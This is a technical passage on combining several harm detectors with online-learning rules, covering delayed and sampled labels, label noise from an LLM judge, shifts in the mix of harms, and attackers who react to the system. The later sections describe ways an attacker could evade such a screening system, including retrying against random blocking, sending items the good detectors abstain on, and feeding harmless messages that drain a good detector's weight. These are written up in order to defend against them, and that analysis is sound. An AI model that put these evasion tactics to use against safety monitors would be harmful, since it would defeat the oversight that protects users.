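If each label arrives D items late, a simple remedy is to run D copies of the aggregator and give each copy every Dth item. Each copy then has the labels for all its earlier items before it handles the next one, so its regret under log loss is at most ln N, and the total regret is at most D ln N. With four detectors and a delay of 1,000 items, this bound is 1,386 nats, or 0.014 per item. For losses between 0 and 1, the same method multiplies the bound by √D, from 263 to about 8,330, or 0.083 per item.

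Under log loss, no rule can avoid a penalty that grows in proportion to the label delay D. Suppose one detector scores each of the first 1,000 items 0, another scores them all 1, and all the items turn out to have the same label. One detector then has no loss. The aggregator has to score every item before it sees a label, so for at least one of the two possible labels it loses at least 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693.

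Delay does more damage when the best detector changes. Dzhamtyrova and Maple (2021), in *Anomaly Detection with Superexperts under Delayed Feedback*, adapted fixed-share to labels that arrive in batches. The weights stay fixed until a batch's labels arrive. The rule then makes one loss step, using each detector's average loss over the batch, followed by one share step. The usual tracking bound holds with batches in place of rounds, but it applies to average losses, so it must be multiplied by the batch size to bound total loss. The table shows the result for four detectors, 100,000 items and ten changes of best detector, which must fall between batches.

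| Items per batch | Bound on tracking regret (nats) | Per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114.5 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 6,836 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 44,775 | 0.45 |

Scoring every item 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 per item, so the guarantee for batches of 1,000 is nearly useless. Averaging also means that 1,000 labels move the weights only as far as one label would. This small update is useful because the rule has to score the whole next batch with the resulting weights.

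Sharing helped a great deal when Dzhamtyrova and Maple tested delays on a benchmark of 58 time series, such as server metrics and machine temperatures. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random ordinary point. When labels arrived 100 points late, the AUC was 0.881 with a share rate of 0.1, 0.696 without sharing, and 0.616 for the best single detector. With immediate labels, the AUC was within 0.003 of a perfect score with or without sharing. These results probably overstate how well the method would work for harm detection. The anomalies in the benchmark come in long windows, so a recent label strongly predicts the next one, whereas a harmful request often sits between harmless ones.

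The delay can also depend on the true label. A fraud victim may complain weeks later, while a harmless message produces no complaint. An operator who labels a message harmless after a few days without a complaint will therefore mislabel any fraud that is reported later.

### Labels for a random sample

An operator who can't review everything can audit a random sample. Theorists call this label-efficient prediction, and *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) gives matching upper and lower bounds for it. The version in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) is Hedge with one change. It requests each item's label with probability ε and divides any observed loss by ε. If ε is 2%, each audited loss counts fifty times, to make up for the losses nobody saw. This correction, called *importance weighting*, makes each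 detector's estimated total loss correct on average.

With K labels in T rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most

T × √(2 ln N / K)

With 2,000 labels, 100,000 items and four detectors, the bound is 3,723, or 0.037 per item. It is 527 when every item has a label, so labeling only 2% of the items makes it about seven times larger. For the same detectors, the bound per item depends only on the number of labels, so a system that handles a million items would also get 0.037 from 2,000 labels, without more reviewers.

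*Prediction, Learning, and Games* also proves that any rule limited to 2,000 labels has an expected regret of at least 313 on some sequence of 100,000 items. Expected regret is an average, so an unlucky choice of audits can lead to higher regret. The book's upper bound on regret that holds with 95% probability is 37,488, or 0.37 per item.

Log loss allows a simpler rule with a much smaller bound. The rule applies the sleeping-expert update only to the audited items and doesn't divide anything by ε. The regret over those items is at most ln N, which is 1.39 nats here. Because the audits are random, they contain on average 2% of the total regret, so the expected regret over all items is at most 1.39/0.02, or 69 nats. The corresponding bound for fixed-share with ten changes is about 3,770 nats. Recovery takes as many labels as before, but the labels take longer to collect. The detector in the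 earlier example that needed 21 labels to catch up would now need about 1,050 items.

Auditing every kind of item at the same rate wastes most of the labels. About 1,796 of the 2,000 audits would go to items that only the general detector scores, where a label can't change the weights, and only about four would go to biology. The operator could instead audit all 200 biology items and 900 each from code and fraud. The table compares the two plans when each narrow detector competes only with its subject's own copy of the general detector. The bounds assume losses between 0 and 1.

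| Subject | Items | Labels at a uniform 2% | Bound per item | Labels when targeted | Bound per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code or fraud (each) | 5,000 | 100 | 0.118 | 900 | 0.039 |
| Biology | 200 | 4 | 0.589 | 200 | 0.083 |

The operator should reserve a few hundred audits for the other 89,800 items, because only those labels can reveal a kind of harm that every narrow detector abstains on. If audit rates differ within a subject, the operator has to divide each loss by the audit rate for that item.

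Labels are also wasted when all the awake detectors give the same score, since no label can then change their relative weights. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) designed rules that request only some labels and still achieve the optimal worst-case guarantee. When one expert is better than the rest in expectation, the number of labels these rules need for T items is at most roughly √T, which is about 316 for 100,000 items.

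### Labels on blocked items only

Suppose reviewers see only what the system blocks. On fraud items, the general detector holds 70% of the awake weight and the fraud detector holds 30%. The general detector scores a harmful request 0.2, and the fraud detector scores it 0.9. The combined score is 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, so the request goes through. Reviewers never see it, so it gets no label, the weights stay the same, and the system will allow the same request every time.

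A single audit would end this. Labeling the request "harmful" would raise the fraud detector's share to 66%, and the next such request would get a combined score of 0.66. Recording the allowed request as harmless would instead cut the share to 5%.

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) named this problem after a person who can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Similarly, a system that reviews only blocked items can find out whether an item is harmful only by blocking it. A learner that never tastes apples it expects to be bad can't discover when it is wrong about them, so it has to taste some of them.

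Those extra tastings can add many mistakes. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) restates the original result for the case where some rule under consideration is always right. Suppose a method would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses on T items if it saw every label. A converted version that sees labels only for the items it flags makes at most M₊ + 2√(T M₋) mistakes on average. With 50 false alarms, 10 misses and 100,000 items, the limit rises from 60 mistakes to 2,050.

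The rate of extra tasting can adapt to what it finds. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes a rule from Helmbold and colleagues that tastes an apple it expects to be bad with probability

√((mistakes + 1) / apples tasted so far)

After 800 tastings, the probability is 5% with one mistake and 10% with seven. The 2020 paper keeps a separate count for each kind of action, because some are much more common than others. A harm-screening system could do the same for each subject, so that a long run with few mistakes on ordinary questions wouldn't reduce the audits on biology.

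Because no real detector is always right, Raman and colleagues give a rule, EXP4.AT, whose performance is compared with that of the best of N imperfect detectors, each of which votes yes or no. The rule flags an item with a probability close to the weighted share of yes votes, plus a small constant, and divides each observed loss by the probability of flagging. Its expected number of mistakes exceeds the best detector's by at most 3√(T ln N), or 1,117 in the running example. The constant is 0.26%, so the rule would block about one in 380 of the items on which every detector voted no.

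Harm screening can avoid that last penalty, because a reviewer can audit an allowed item without blocking it, using only the reviewer's time. Letting reviewers choose the order in which they work through a backlog is a weaker remedy. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyses a learner that can choose the order of items but sees only the labels of those it flags. When no available rule is perfect, the learner's worst-case regret still grows at least roughly as the square root of the number of items.

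Labels can also be limited to the items a filter lets through. Raman and colleagues give the example of a spam filter whose users rarely check their spam folders. A harm filter that relies on user reports has the same gap, so it needs appeals or audits of blocked items to learn about its false alarms.

### Wrong labels

The guarantees hold for whatever labels the rule receives, so the aggregator learns to agree with the labeller even when the labeller is wrong. How much this matters depends on whether the labeller's mistakes are related to the detectors'.

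Random labelling mistakes are fairly harmless if the loss is the distance between score and label. If a labeller reverses 10% of labels regardless of the item, a detector's expected measured loss is 0.1 + 0.8 × its true loss. The detectors' expected ranking stays the same, but the measured differences between them shrink to 80% of their true size, so the bound on expected true regret grows from 263 to 329.

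Wrong labels do more damage under log loss because it heavily penalizes confident predictions that disagree with the label. Suppose one detector always gives the true label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.9. If 10% of labels are reversed, their average measured losses are 0.47 and 0.33, so the aggregator gives more weight to the less accurate detector. Limiting scores to between 0.1 and 0.9 would remove the difference but also discard useful information.

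Label errors are worse when the labeller and a detector share a blind spot. Some operators use a large language model to supply labels, as Ghosh and colleagues did with GPT-4 for AEGIS. Suppose such a model labels blunt requests for help with fraud correctly but labels softly worded ones harmless, and the general detector has the same weakness. It gives each of 200 harmful, softly worded requests a score of 0.2, while the fraud detector gives each one 0.95. The two detectors give identical scores on every other fraud item, so only the softly worded requests affect their relative weights.

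| Soft request | Fraud detector's share of the weight | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 0.575 | block |
| 2nd | 5.9% | 0.244 | allow |
| 3rd | 0.4% | 0.203 | allow |

The system decides the first request correctly, but the judge's first label reverses its decision, and the remaining 199 requests all go through. Under the true labels, the aggregator's log loss on the 200 requests is about 310 higher than the fraud detector's, although the guaranteed limit is 1.39. Under the judge's labels, the guarantee holds and the fraud detector appears to be by far the worse of the two.

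Adding a few human labels to the judge's labels doesn't fix this. Each wrong label on a soft request divides the ratio of the fraud detector's weight to the general detector's by 16, and each correct label multiplies it by 4.75, so humans would have to supply nearly two correct labels to offset each wrong one from the judge. Updating the weights only from the human labels works better. If humans audit a random 2% of all items, the expected true regret against the fraud detector is at most 69, as calculated above. In this example, 2,000 correct labels protect better than 100,000 from a judge that shares a detector's blind spot. The operator can still use the judge's labels to find items for humans to review, particularly those on which the judge disagrees with a detector.

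Attackers who can influence the labels may also corrupt them deliberately, choosing the mistakes that do the most damage.

### Running only some of the detectors

When each detector is a large language model, an operator may be able to run only one or two per item. The operator can then use the label to calculate losses only for the detectors it ran. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, showed that a rule that consults M of N experts in each round can keep its regret over T rounds to the order of √((N/M) T ln N). Consulting one detector instead of four therefore doubles the bound, and consulting one instead of 20 multiplies it by about 4.5.

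If the operator always runs the detector with the highest weight, the other detectors' records can't improve. Reviewing only blocked items creates the same problem. The operator can avoid it by giving each detector some probability of being run and dividing its observed loss by that probability.

Another approach is to infer how the unconsulted detectors would have done. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, studied a forecasting system that either uses its own forecast or requests one from an expert. The system first learns a statistical model from an archive of past outcomes and the forecasts of every available expert. In this model, some influences are common to all the experts and others affect only one, and both can change over time.

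One consultation then updates the system's beliefs about every expert. Within one regime of the model, if the consulted expert's forecast differs from what the system expected, the estimate for another expert moves by

(covariance of the two / variance of the consulted expert) × surprise

If two experts have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, a forecast from one that is 0.1 higher than expected raises the estimate for the other by 0.08 and cuts the variance of that estimate by 64%. The system keeps updating its estimates for unavailable experts, so it already has an estimate for an expert that returns.

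Montreuil and colleagues tested the system on three forecasting datasets with four experts each. Its average cost was lower than that of eight competing methods on all three datasets, and 9.6% below the best competitor's on one of them. On another, with a fee of 0.22, the system paid for a forecast in only 8 of 472 rounds. Keeping the records of experts that left and returned reduced the cost only slightly, from 2.915 to 2.906 on the dataset with the larger gain.

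The regret guarantee is much harder to carry over to harm screening. It requires accurate candidate models, and either an archive for identifying the inaccurate ones or live feedback on which expert would have had a lower loss. A forecaster also sees the true outcome after every round, whether or not it paid for advice, but an operator with few labels does not. An archive can't show how detectors will behave on a new threat.

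### Combining detectors without labels

Agreement between detectors gives some information about their accuracy. *Data programming*, a method for building training sets, uses this information to combine rough rules called labelling functions, each of which votes for a label or abstains.

Suppose three detectors vote on the same items. Each is equally accurate on harmful and harmless items, and their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Let c be a detector's accuracy minus its error rate, so that 90% accuracy gives c = 0.8. For any two detectors, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is then the product of their values of c. With three detectors there are three such products, and

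c₁ = √(product₁₂ × product₁₃ / product₂₃)

If detectors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives c₁ = 0.8, so detector 1 is 90% accurate. The others come out at 80% and 70%, all without a single label. (The agreement rates would be the same if every detector were wrong as often as these are right, so the operator also has to assume that they are better than chance.)

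Abstentions limit the method because the formula needs three detectors that each overlap with the other two. In the four-detector system, a narrow detector overlaps only with the general one. That gives one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies, which isn't enough to separate them, however much traffic there is.

Assuming that detectors err independently, in place of using labels, is a strong assumption. Suppose detectors 2 and 3 are 70% accurate but always vote the same way, perhaps because one vendor trained both on the same data. Detector 1 is still 90% accurate and independent of them. The formula now estimates detector 1's accuracy at 66% and that of the two weaker detectors at 100%. Karne found that real detectors' misses overlap, which suggests that operators should expect errors of this kind.

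Balsubramani and Freund developed a method that doesn't assume independence. The operator first uses a modest set of labelled items to estimate a lower limit on each detector's accuracy. Given the detectors' votes on unlabelled items, the aggregator then chooses the scores with the lowest worst-case error across all sets of true labels consistent with those limits. For a specialist, the accuracy limit applies only to the items on which it is awake.

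For example, suppose that each of three detectors is wrong on at most 12% of items, so their error rates add up to at most 36%. On the unlabelled items, all three agree 70% of the time, and each one is outvoted by the other two on a separate 10%. At least one detector must be wrong wherever they disagree, which accounts for 30 of those 36 percentage points. Every item the majority gets wrong adds at least one error beyond these, so the majority can be wrong on at most 6% of items, half the limit for a single detector. If the three had always agreed, the limit would have stayed at 12%.

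This guarantee holds only if the accuracy limits still apply to current traffic. The operator measured them on older labelled items, and if three detectors all miss a new threat, they will agree that it is harmless.

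## Do the guarantees hold when the mix of harms changes?

The definition of regret can be rearranged into an identity:

aggregator's loss = comparator's loss + regret

The bounds limit only the second term. They hold for every sequence of items, however the traffic changes, but a change can still raise the comparator's loss. How much that matters for harm detectors depends on what has changed.

### Subjects that don't overlap

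In the earlier example of a mix shift, tax season raises the share of fraud items from 5% to 15%. If the general detector has a separate copy for each subject, the weights need no correction, because the extra fraud items only add evidence about the fraud detector and the general detector's fraud copy. The weights would stay right even if the operator stopped updating them.

The average loss can still rise. Suppose the best available loss is 0.2 on fraud items and 0.05 on everything else. If fraud grows from 5% to 15% of items, the average loss rises 26%, from 0.0575 to 0.0725, even though no detector has become worse. An operator who tracks only the overall average might look for a fault that doesn't exist, so it's better to track the loss for each subject.

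A predictor that no longer learns can have similar protection. Sun and colleagues build one by averaging the weights from a finished training run. Their guarantee assumes a fixed distribution, but it concerns the average loss within each group. That average stays the same when the groups' frequencies change, as long as the mix of items within each group doesn't. Overlapping groups make this condition harder to meet. For instance, if more fraud messages start arriving in Tagalog, the mix within the fraud group has changed.

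### Detectors that overlap

A change in the mix of harms can seriously hurt the aggregator's performance if the general detector has one weight for all subjects. Suppose the general detector has a log loss of 0.1 on each fraud item and 0.5 on each code attack, and each narrow detector has a log loss of 0.3 on its own subject. The aggregator should then follow the general detector on fraud and the code detector on code.

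Under sleeping-expert weighting with η = 1, each fraud item multiplies the ratio of the general detector's weight to the fraud detector's by e^0.2. Once the code detector leads on code items, each code item divides that ratio by the same factor, because the general detector loses weight while the fraud detector abstains. The general detector can therefore stay ahead of the fraud detector on fraud items only while fraud items outnumber code items.

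After 8,000 fraud items and 2,000 code items, the general detector outweighs the fraud detector by a factor of about e^1,200. If the frequencies then reverse, this lead disappears after another 10,000 items. The fraud detector then decides the fraud items, and the loss on them triples from 0.1 to 0.3, even though the general detector did better on every fraud item. The guarantee still holds because the aggregator now loses 0.3 on every item, while the general detector averages 0.42 under the new mix.

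Adding a detector can cause the same problem. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, prove this for AdaNormalHedge, the rule without a learning rate. Half the items in their example belong to a subgroup. One expert is always wrong on the subgroup and always right elsewhere, and a specialist has a loss of 0.2 on the subgroup. Together they give an average loss of about 0.1. A third expert, with a loss of 0.2 on every item, then joins. It has a better overall record than the first expert, so the rule uses it at least half the time outside the subgroup, where the first expert makes no mistakes. The average loss rises to at least 0.15. (Blum and Lykouris present this as a problem of incentives, since a group could do better by hiding one of its predictors.)

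Their remedy is to run separate weights for every combination of groups, such as "fraud and code" or "fraud but not code". Ten subjects give 1,024 combinations. Under log loss, the total bound for ten narrow detectors and a general one would be at most 1,024 × ln 11, or about 2,455 nats (0.025 per item over 100,000 items). That is tolerable, but the number of combinations doubles with each new subject, and many would have hardly any labels. Sun and colleagues prove that fitting each combination separately performs poorly when there are many groups. Blum and Lykouris left open whether an efficient rule could avoid the problem without listing the combinations.

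Separate weights for each subject are worth having in a system with a few subjects, but they don't help with differences that the subject labels miss. If one fraud detector is better on blunt requests and another on soft ones, a move towards soft requests changes which detector is best, and the aggregator can't distinguish this from detector drift.

### When a detector's accuracy changes

Fixed-share can follow detector drift, but only labels from rounds when the detector is awake help it recover. The earlier example needed 21 such labels at a share rate of 0.0001. A biology detector that wakes once in 500 items would need 10,500 items to collect them, even if every item were labeled. If reviewers label a random 2% of items, it would need 525,000, which would take about seven weeks at 10,000 items a day.

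A higher share rate is reasonable for a rare subject that has its own weights. At a rate of 0.01, recovery takes 11 labels instead of 21, and rounds without a change add only about 2 nats to the bound over 200 biology items.

*Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (Lu and Zhang, 2019) gives a tracking bound for losses between 0 and 1 that shrinks when losses change slowly. The bound depends on the largest change in any detector's loss from one item to the next, squared and summed over all rounds. This suits forecasting electricity demand better than detecting harm, because consecutive messages can differ completely even when no detector has drifted. If the largest change in loss is typically 0.3, the bound for ten switches of the best detector in 100,000 rounds is about 2,050, not much below the 2,420 for ordinary fixed-share.

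If every detector gets worse at once, reweighting can't restore the lost accuracy. This is a realistic risk for probes that all read the activations of one AI model, since an update to that model may shift all their scores.

### New threats and rounds when every detector sleeps

Suppose a hundred harmful requests of a new kind arrive while only the general detector is awake, and it scores each one 0.05, so all of them pass. The combined system's log loss is about 3.0 per request, or 300 in total. The general detector's own loss is also 300, so the regret is exactly zero. With several detectors awake, the regret may not be zero, but it can stay under the usual limit while every request passes. An operator who suspects a new threat should therefore check the best detector's loss on labelled items, not the regret. The operator can fix the problem by adding a new detector mid-run.

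Sometimes a detector that would recognise the threat is asleep. A fraud detector might be asleep for a scam written as a poem because a subject filter classed the message as fiction. Awake-round regret doesn't count this miss. The operator can look for such cases by running the sleeping detectors on a random 1% of items and recording their scores without using them in the combined prediction. A high score from a detector that should have been irrelevant is a good reason to send the item to a reviewer.

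Rounds on which every detector abstains don't affect the regret, and Gaillard and colleagues, Devaine and colleagues, and the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) all assume that no such rounds occur. A live system needs a default decision for those rounds.

Take a system whose detectors read only text and images, and send it 2,000 voice messages, of which 20 are harmful.

- Allowing them all lets 20 harmful messages through.
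- Blocking them all stops 1,980 harmless ones.
- Reviewing them all takes about 17 hours at 30 seconds each.

If review is impossible and a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, blocking an item is better than allowing it when its probability of harm is above 1/(1 + c). For an item with a 1% probability of harm, blocking is better only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

The operator may not know how often uncovered items are harmful, but can estimate this by adding four artificial detectors that always give the scores 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and are awake only when every real detector is asleep. The aggregator then learns from audits which constant fits best, with a log-loss regret of at most ln 4, and the real detectors' relative weights don't change. This gives a sensible default for the whole category, but it can't separate the 20 harmful messages from the rest,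 which would require a detector that can process audio. The operator should also count the uncovered items, because a sudden rise is visible without labels.

### Rare harms and unequal costs

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 items are harmful, and the loss on each item is the distance between its score and its label. A system that gives every harmful item a score of 0 loses 100 on them. The basic regret bound, √((T/2) ln N), is about 833 for four detectors, so a system could miss every harmful item and still satisfy the bound.

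If a miss is weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, losses range up to L = 100, and the bound, L√((T/2) ln N), is 100 times larger too. The bound is still more than eight times the loss from missing everything.

De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, describe an earlier bound that does better when the best detector's own total loss, L*, is small. For losses between 0 and σ, the regret is at most

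4√( L* × (σT − L*)/T × ln N ) + 39σ × max(1, ln N)

The table shows both bounds for a system of four detectors that each score every item. The best detector scores harmless items 0.01 and harmful ones 0.95.

| Cost of a miss | Loss from missing all 100 | Basic bound | Small-loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 833 | 523 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 83,255 | 10,232 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 832,555 | 72,305 |

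The small-loss bound is weak in the first row because the best detector's loss isn't small. A score of 0.01 is good for a harmless item, but 999,900 such scores add up to a loss of 9,999. This matters less when misses are weighted heavily, and in the last row the bound falls below the loss from missing everything. About three quarters of the bound there comes from its second term, which grows with σ. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) shows that terms of this kind, which researchers often treat as negligible, can exceed the main term, and gives an algorithm whose bound has none. De Rooij and colleagues' own rule, AdaHedge, halves the first term. It also doesn't require the range of losses in advance, which helps an operator who hasn't decided how heavily to weight misses.

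Lu and Zhang give a small-loss bound on tracking regret, meaning one that is lower when the best sequence of detectors has a low loss. With four detectors, ten changes and 100,000 items, their bound is about 700 if that sequence has a loss of 0.1 on every item, compared with 2,420 for ordinary fixed-share. However, the learning rate has to be set using the sequence's total squared loss, which nobody knows until the run ends.

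Abstention helps with rare harms more than any of these refinements do. Suppose all 100 harmful items are about biology, and the biology detector is active on only 2,000 of the million items, including those 100. It competes only with the general detector's biology copy. With a learning rate set for 2,000 rounds, the basic bound for this comparison is √(1,000 × ln 2), or 26, instead of 833. This bound leaves out the harmless items that made the earlier guarantee meaningless. The approach works only if the filter that activates the biology detector doesn't miss harmful items.

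### Low regret and missed harms

Under log loss, the regret against any of four detectors is at most 1.39 over the whole million items, but an aggregator can have low log-loss regret and still miss every harmful item.

Hedge could combine the detector from the table, which separates harmful from harmless items perfectly, with a "detector" that gives every item a score of 0.008 without reading it. The second detector would score the 999,900 harmless items slightly better.

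| Detector | Log loss on harmless items | Log loss on harmful items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real detector (0.01 or 0.95) | 10,049 | 5 | 10,054 |
| Constant (always 0.008) | 8,031 | 483 | 8,514 |

If the harmful items are evenly spaced, Hedge soon gives almost all the weight to the constant and allows all 100 of them. Its regret against the constant is at most 0.69, and it beats the real detector by about 1,540. Lowering the blocking threshold hardly helps, because the combined score is almost the same for every item.

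Counting each harmless label as a tenth of a harmful one solves this example. The weights then shrink by the full log loss on harmful items and by a tenth of it on harmless ones. With the same spacing, the system misses the first harmful item and blocks the other 99. If we rescale the losses so that a harmless label has weight 1 and a harmful one has weight 10, the regret bound grows from ln 2 to 10 ln 2, or about 6.9, which is still tiny. Recalibrating the real detector would also work. If its scores on harmless items fell from 0.01 to 0.001, its total loss would be about 1,005 and it would win easily.

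A regret bound can limit the number of misses when the comparator's total loss is small. At a threshold of 0.5, every miss adds at least ln 2 to the aggregator's log loss, so

number of misses ≤ (detector's total log loss + regret bound) / ln 2

For the 2,000 biology items, the detector's total log loss is 24.2 and the regret bound is 0.69, so the aggregator can miss at most 35 of the 100 harmful items. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduces that limit to 10 but allows up to 236 false alarms among the 1,900 harmless items. Applied to all million items, the same formula allows about 14,500 misses, which is too many to rule out missing all 100 harmful biology items.

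Switching to another loss doesn't remove the difficulty. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with squared loss that is easy to adapt to harm detection. In the adapted version, half of 1,000 items are harmful, and a detector that gives only scores of 0 or 1 gets 80% of each kind right. Its squared loss is 200, compared with 250 for a constant score of 0.5. But if a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the right threshold for blocking is 0.1. The detector then makes 100 misses and 100 false alarms, for a weighted total of 1,000. The constant score leads the system to block everything, for a total of 500. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded loss of the usual kind, which rewards honest probabilities, is safe for every possible weighting of errors.

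Calibration is a useful separate check. Scores are calibrated if, for instance, 30% of items scored 0.3 are harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues show that anyone who acts on calibrated scores does about as well as if they had acted on the overall frequency of harm, however they weigh different errors. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) builds on this result. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that, under its own definition of regret, a forecasting procedure is calibrated exactly when no decision maker regrets following it.

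The overall frequency is a weak comparator when harm is rare. A constant score of 0.0001 for the million items is perfectly calibrated but detects no harmful items. A change in the mix of harms can also make the scores miscalibrated even when the weights are still right. Suppose 300 of 1,000 items scored 0.3 are harmful. If those kinds of harm become twice as common, 600 harmful items and 700 harmless ones will get that score, so it should now be about 0.46. An operator should therefore recheck thresholds after the mix changes, even if every detector is as accurate as before.

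Measuring the miss rate directly is hard because a random audit of 2,000 items would contain only 0.2 harmful ones on average. The practical alternative is to keep a set of known harmful items for each subject and retest the system on it whenever the weights or thresholds change. If the system blocks all 100 items in such a set, the true miss rate on items of that kind could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Random audits are still better for checking false alarms, since almost every audited item is harmless.

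An operator who sets targets for each subject may find that they conflict. Blum and Lykouris describe two groups of 100 items with 20 in common. The 80 items found only in the first group are all harmful, the 80 found only in the second are all harmless, and the shared items are harmful half the time, with no way to tell which. On the first group, a detector that allows the shared items has a miss rate of 1/9 and no false alarms. Another detector blocks them, which gives it a false-alarm rate of 1/9 and no misses on the second group. Each detector's miss and false-alarm rates average 1/18 on its own group, but any combined system has an average of at least 1/4 on one of the groups. This conflict doesn't arise when counting total errors, because each error counts equally in both groups, whereas an error changes a miss or false-alarm rate much more in a group with few harmful or harmless items,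 respectively.

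## What changes when an attacker reacts to the system?

An attacker can watch which requests get through and choose the next one accordingly. Most of the earlier bounds still hold, including the ln N limit and the tracking bound for fixed-share, because their proofs already let an adversary choose every item and label. They hold even if the attacker sees the current weights, because the weights can be computed from past scores and labels, which the adversary in the proofs already knows. Results that need randomness in the traffic no longer hold. For example, the fast rates of Sun and colleagues assume independent items.

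### Averaging scores or picking a detector at random

Some versions of Hedge, including the one in AEGIS, pick one detector at random each round instead of averaging. With four detectors, 100,000 items and losses between 0 and 1, the limit of 263 applies to the average over the random draws, as long as the attacker chooses each item before the draw. With 95% probability, chance variation in the draws adds at most another 387. If the attacker can see the draw before choosing the item, the limit no longer holds. For example, if two detectors always disagree, the attacker can always send an item that the chosen detector gets wrong, even though the better of the two is wrong at most half the time. Averaging avoids this attack because it involves no random draw.

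The blocking threshold takes away part of this advantage. Suppose one detector scores every item 0 and the other scores every item 1. An attacker who knows the weights can work out the combined score, then send a harmless item when it is above 0.5 and a harmful one otherwise. Every decision is then wrong, but the regret bound still holds because it covers only the scores. Blocking at random, with a probability equal to the combined score, would extend the guarantee to the expected number of wrong decisions. But it would also help attackers who retry, since a request blocked 90% of the time has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent tries.

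### Had the system followed another detector

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning against an opponent who reacts. Ordinary regret evaluates the comparator on the items the attacker sent in response to the system, but the attacker would have sent different items if the system had followed another detector.

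Let ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the system has followed detectors x₁ to xₜ. For a comparator y, ordinary regret subtracts the sum of ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) from the system's total loss. Each term assumes the system switched to y only for that round and the attacker didn't notice. *Policy regret* instead subtracts the sum of ℓₜ(y, …, y), the loss if the system had followed y from the start and the attacker had reacted to that.

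For example, suppose an attacker tries one softly worded request, which detector A would allow and detector B would block. If the system blocks it, the attacker leaves, but if it gets through, the attacker returns with 1,000 requests that both detectors miss. A system that follows A misses all 1,001 requests. B would have missed 1,000 of those requests, so the ordinary regret is 1. But if the system had followed B, the attacker would have left after the first request and the system would have missed none, so the policy regret is 1,001.

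No rule can prevent this in general. For any rule, Arora and colleagues construct an attacker that reacts only to the system's first choice, yet makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds while ordinary regret stays at zero. They also note that an algorithm can get low ordinary regret by provoking reactions that hurt every option equally.

Their positive result requires an attacker who reacts only to the last m choices. The system follows one detector for a batch of τ items and updates once per batch, using the average loss. After the first m items of a batch, the attacker is reacting only to the current detector. If the underlying rule has ordinary regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

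τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The rule must learn only from the detector it followed, because the other detectors' scores on the same items don't show what the attacker would have sent them. EXP3, the standard rule of this kind, gives a bound of about 29,800, or 0.30 per item, for four detectors, 100,000 items, m = 10 and batches of about 100.

Better algorithms can't help much. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that an attacker who remembers only two choices can force policy regret of order T^(2/3), even if the system sees every option's loss. They also warn that published bounds of order √T "against adaptive adversaries" use the ordinary definition of regret, not policy regret. A short memory is also a poor assumption for harm screening, since an attacker can write down any wording that works.

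Keeping policy regret low can conflict with keeping ordinary regret low, so policy regret isn't simply a stricter version of ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which repeating the same option earns 0.5 per round. Switching after two identical choices earns 1, but a player whose previous two choices differed earns 0. The best policy is never to switch, yet its ordinary regret is large because a one-off switch in any round would have earned 0.5 more. The only way to keep ordinary regret low in this game is to earn almost nothing. The conflict disappears when both sides pursue their own gain with stable low-regret rules such as Hedge, where "stable" means that a few recent moves barely change what they do next. An attacker who switches format after one block isn't stable in this sense.

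Ordinary regret remains a fair measure of how well the system used its detectors on past traffic. An operator has to follow a different detector for a while to learn how attackers would respond to it.

### Silence, steering and false labels

An attacker can look for items on which the good detectors abstain. Those detectors' weights don't change, and the rounds don't count towards the regret against them, so the guarantee holds however many such items get through. But if every detector takes part in the share step, a good detector loses weight while it abstains. In the earlier example, the biology detector's share of the vote fell from 90% to 65% after it abstained on 7,500 labelled items. An attacker can supply such items, all of them harmless. Restricting the share step to detectors that are awake prevents this loss.

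Other items shift weight towards a weak detector. Suppose the fraud detector scores fraudulent requests 0.9 and suspicious but harmless messages 0.6, while the general detector scores everything 0.2. Under log loss with η = 1, each suspicious but harmless message halves the fraud detector's weight relative to the general detector's. If the two start with equal weights, ten such messages leave the ratio at 1 to 1,024, and the next five fraudulent requests get through even if each one is labelled at once. The combined system's total loss still stays within ln 2 of the fraud detector's. The update is correct, since the fraud detector did score worse on those ten messages, but log loss allows better scores on ten harmless messages to offset several missed frauds. Fixed-share with a rate of 0.01 limits how far the weight can fall, so three requests get through instead of five. Capping the number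 of labels that any one account can contribute would help more.

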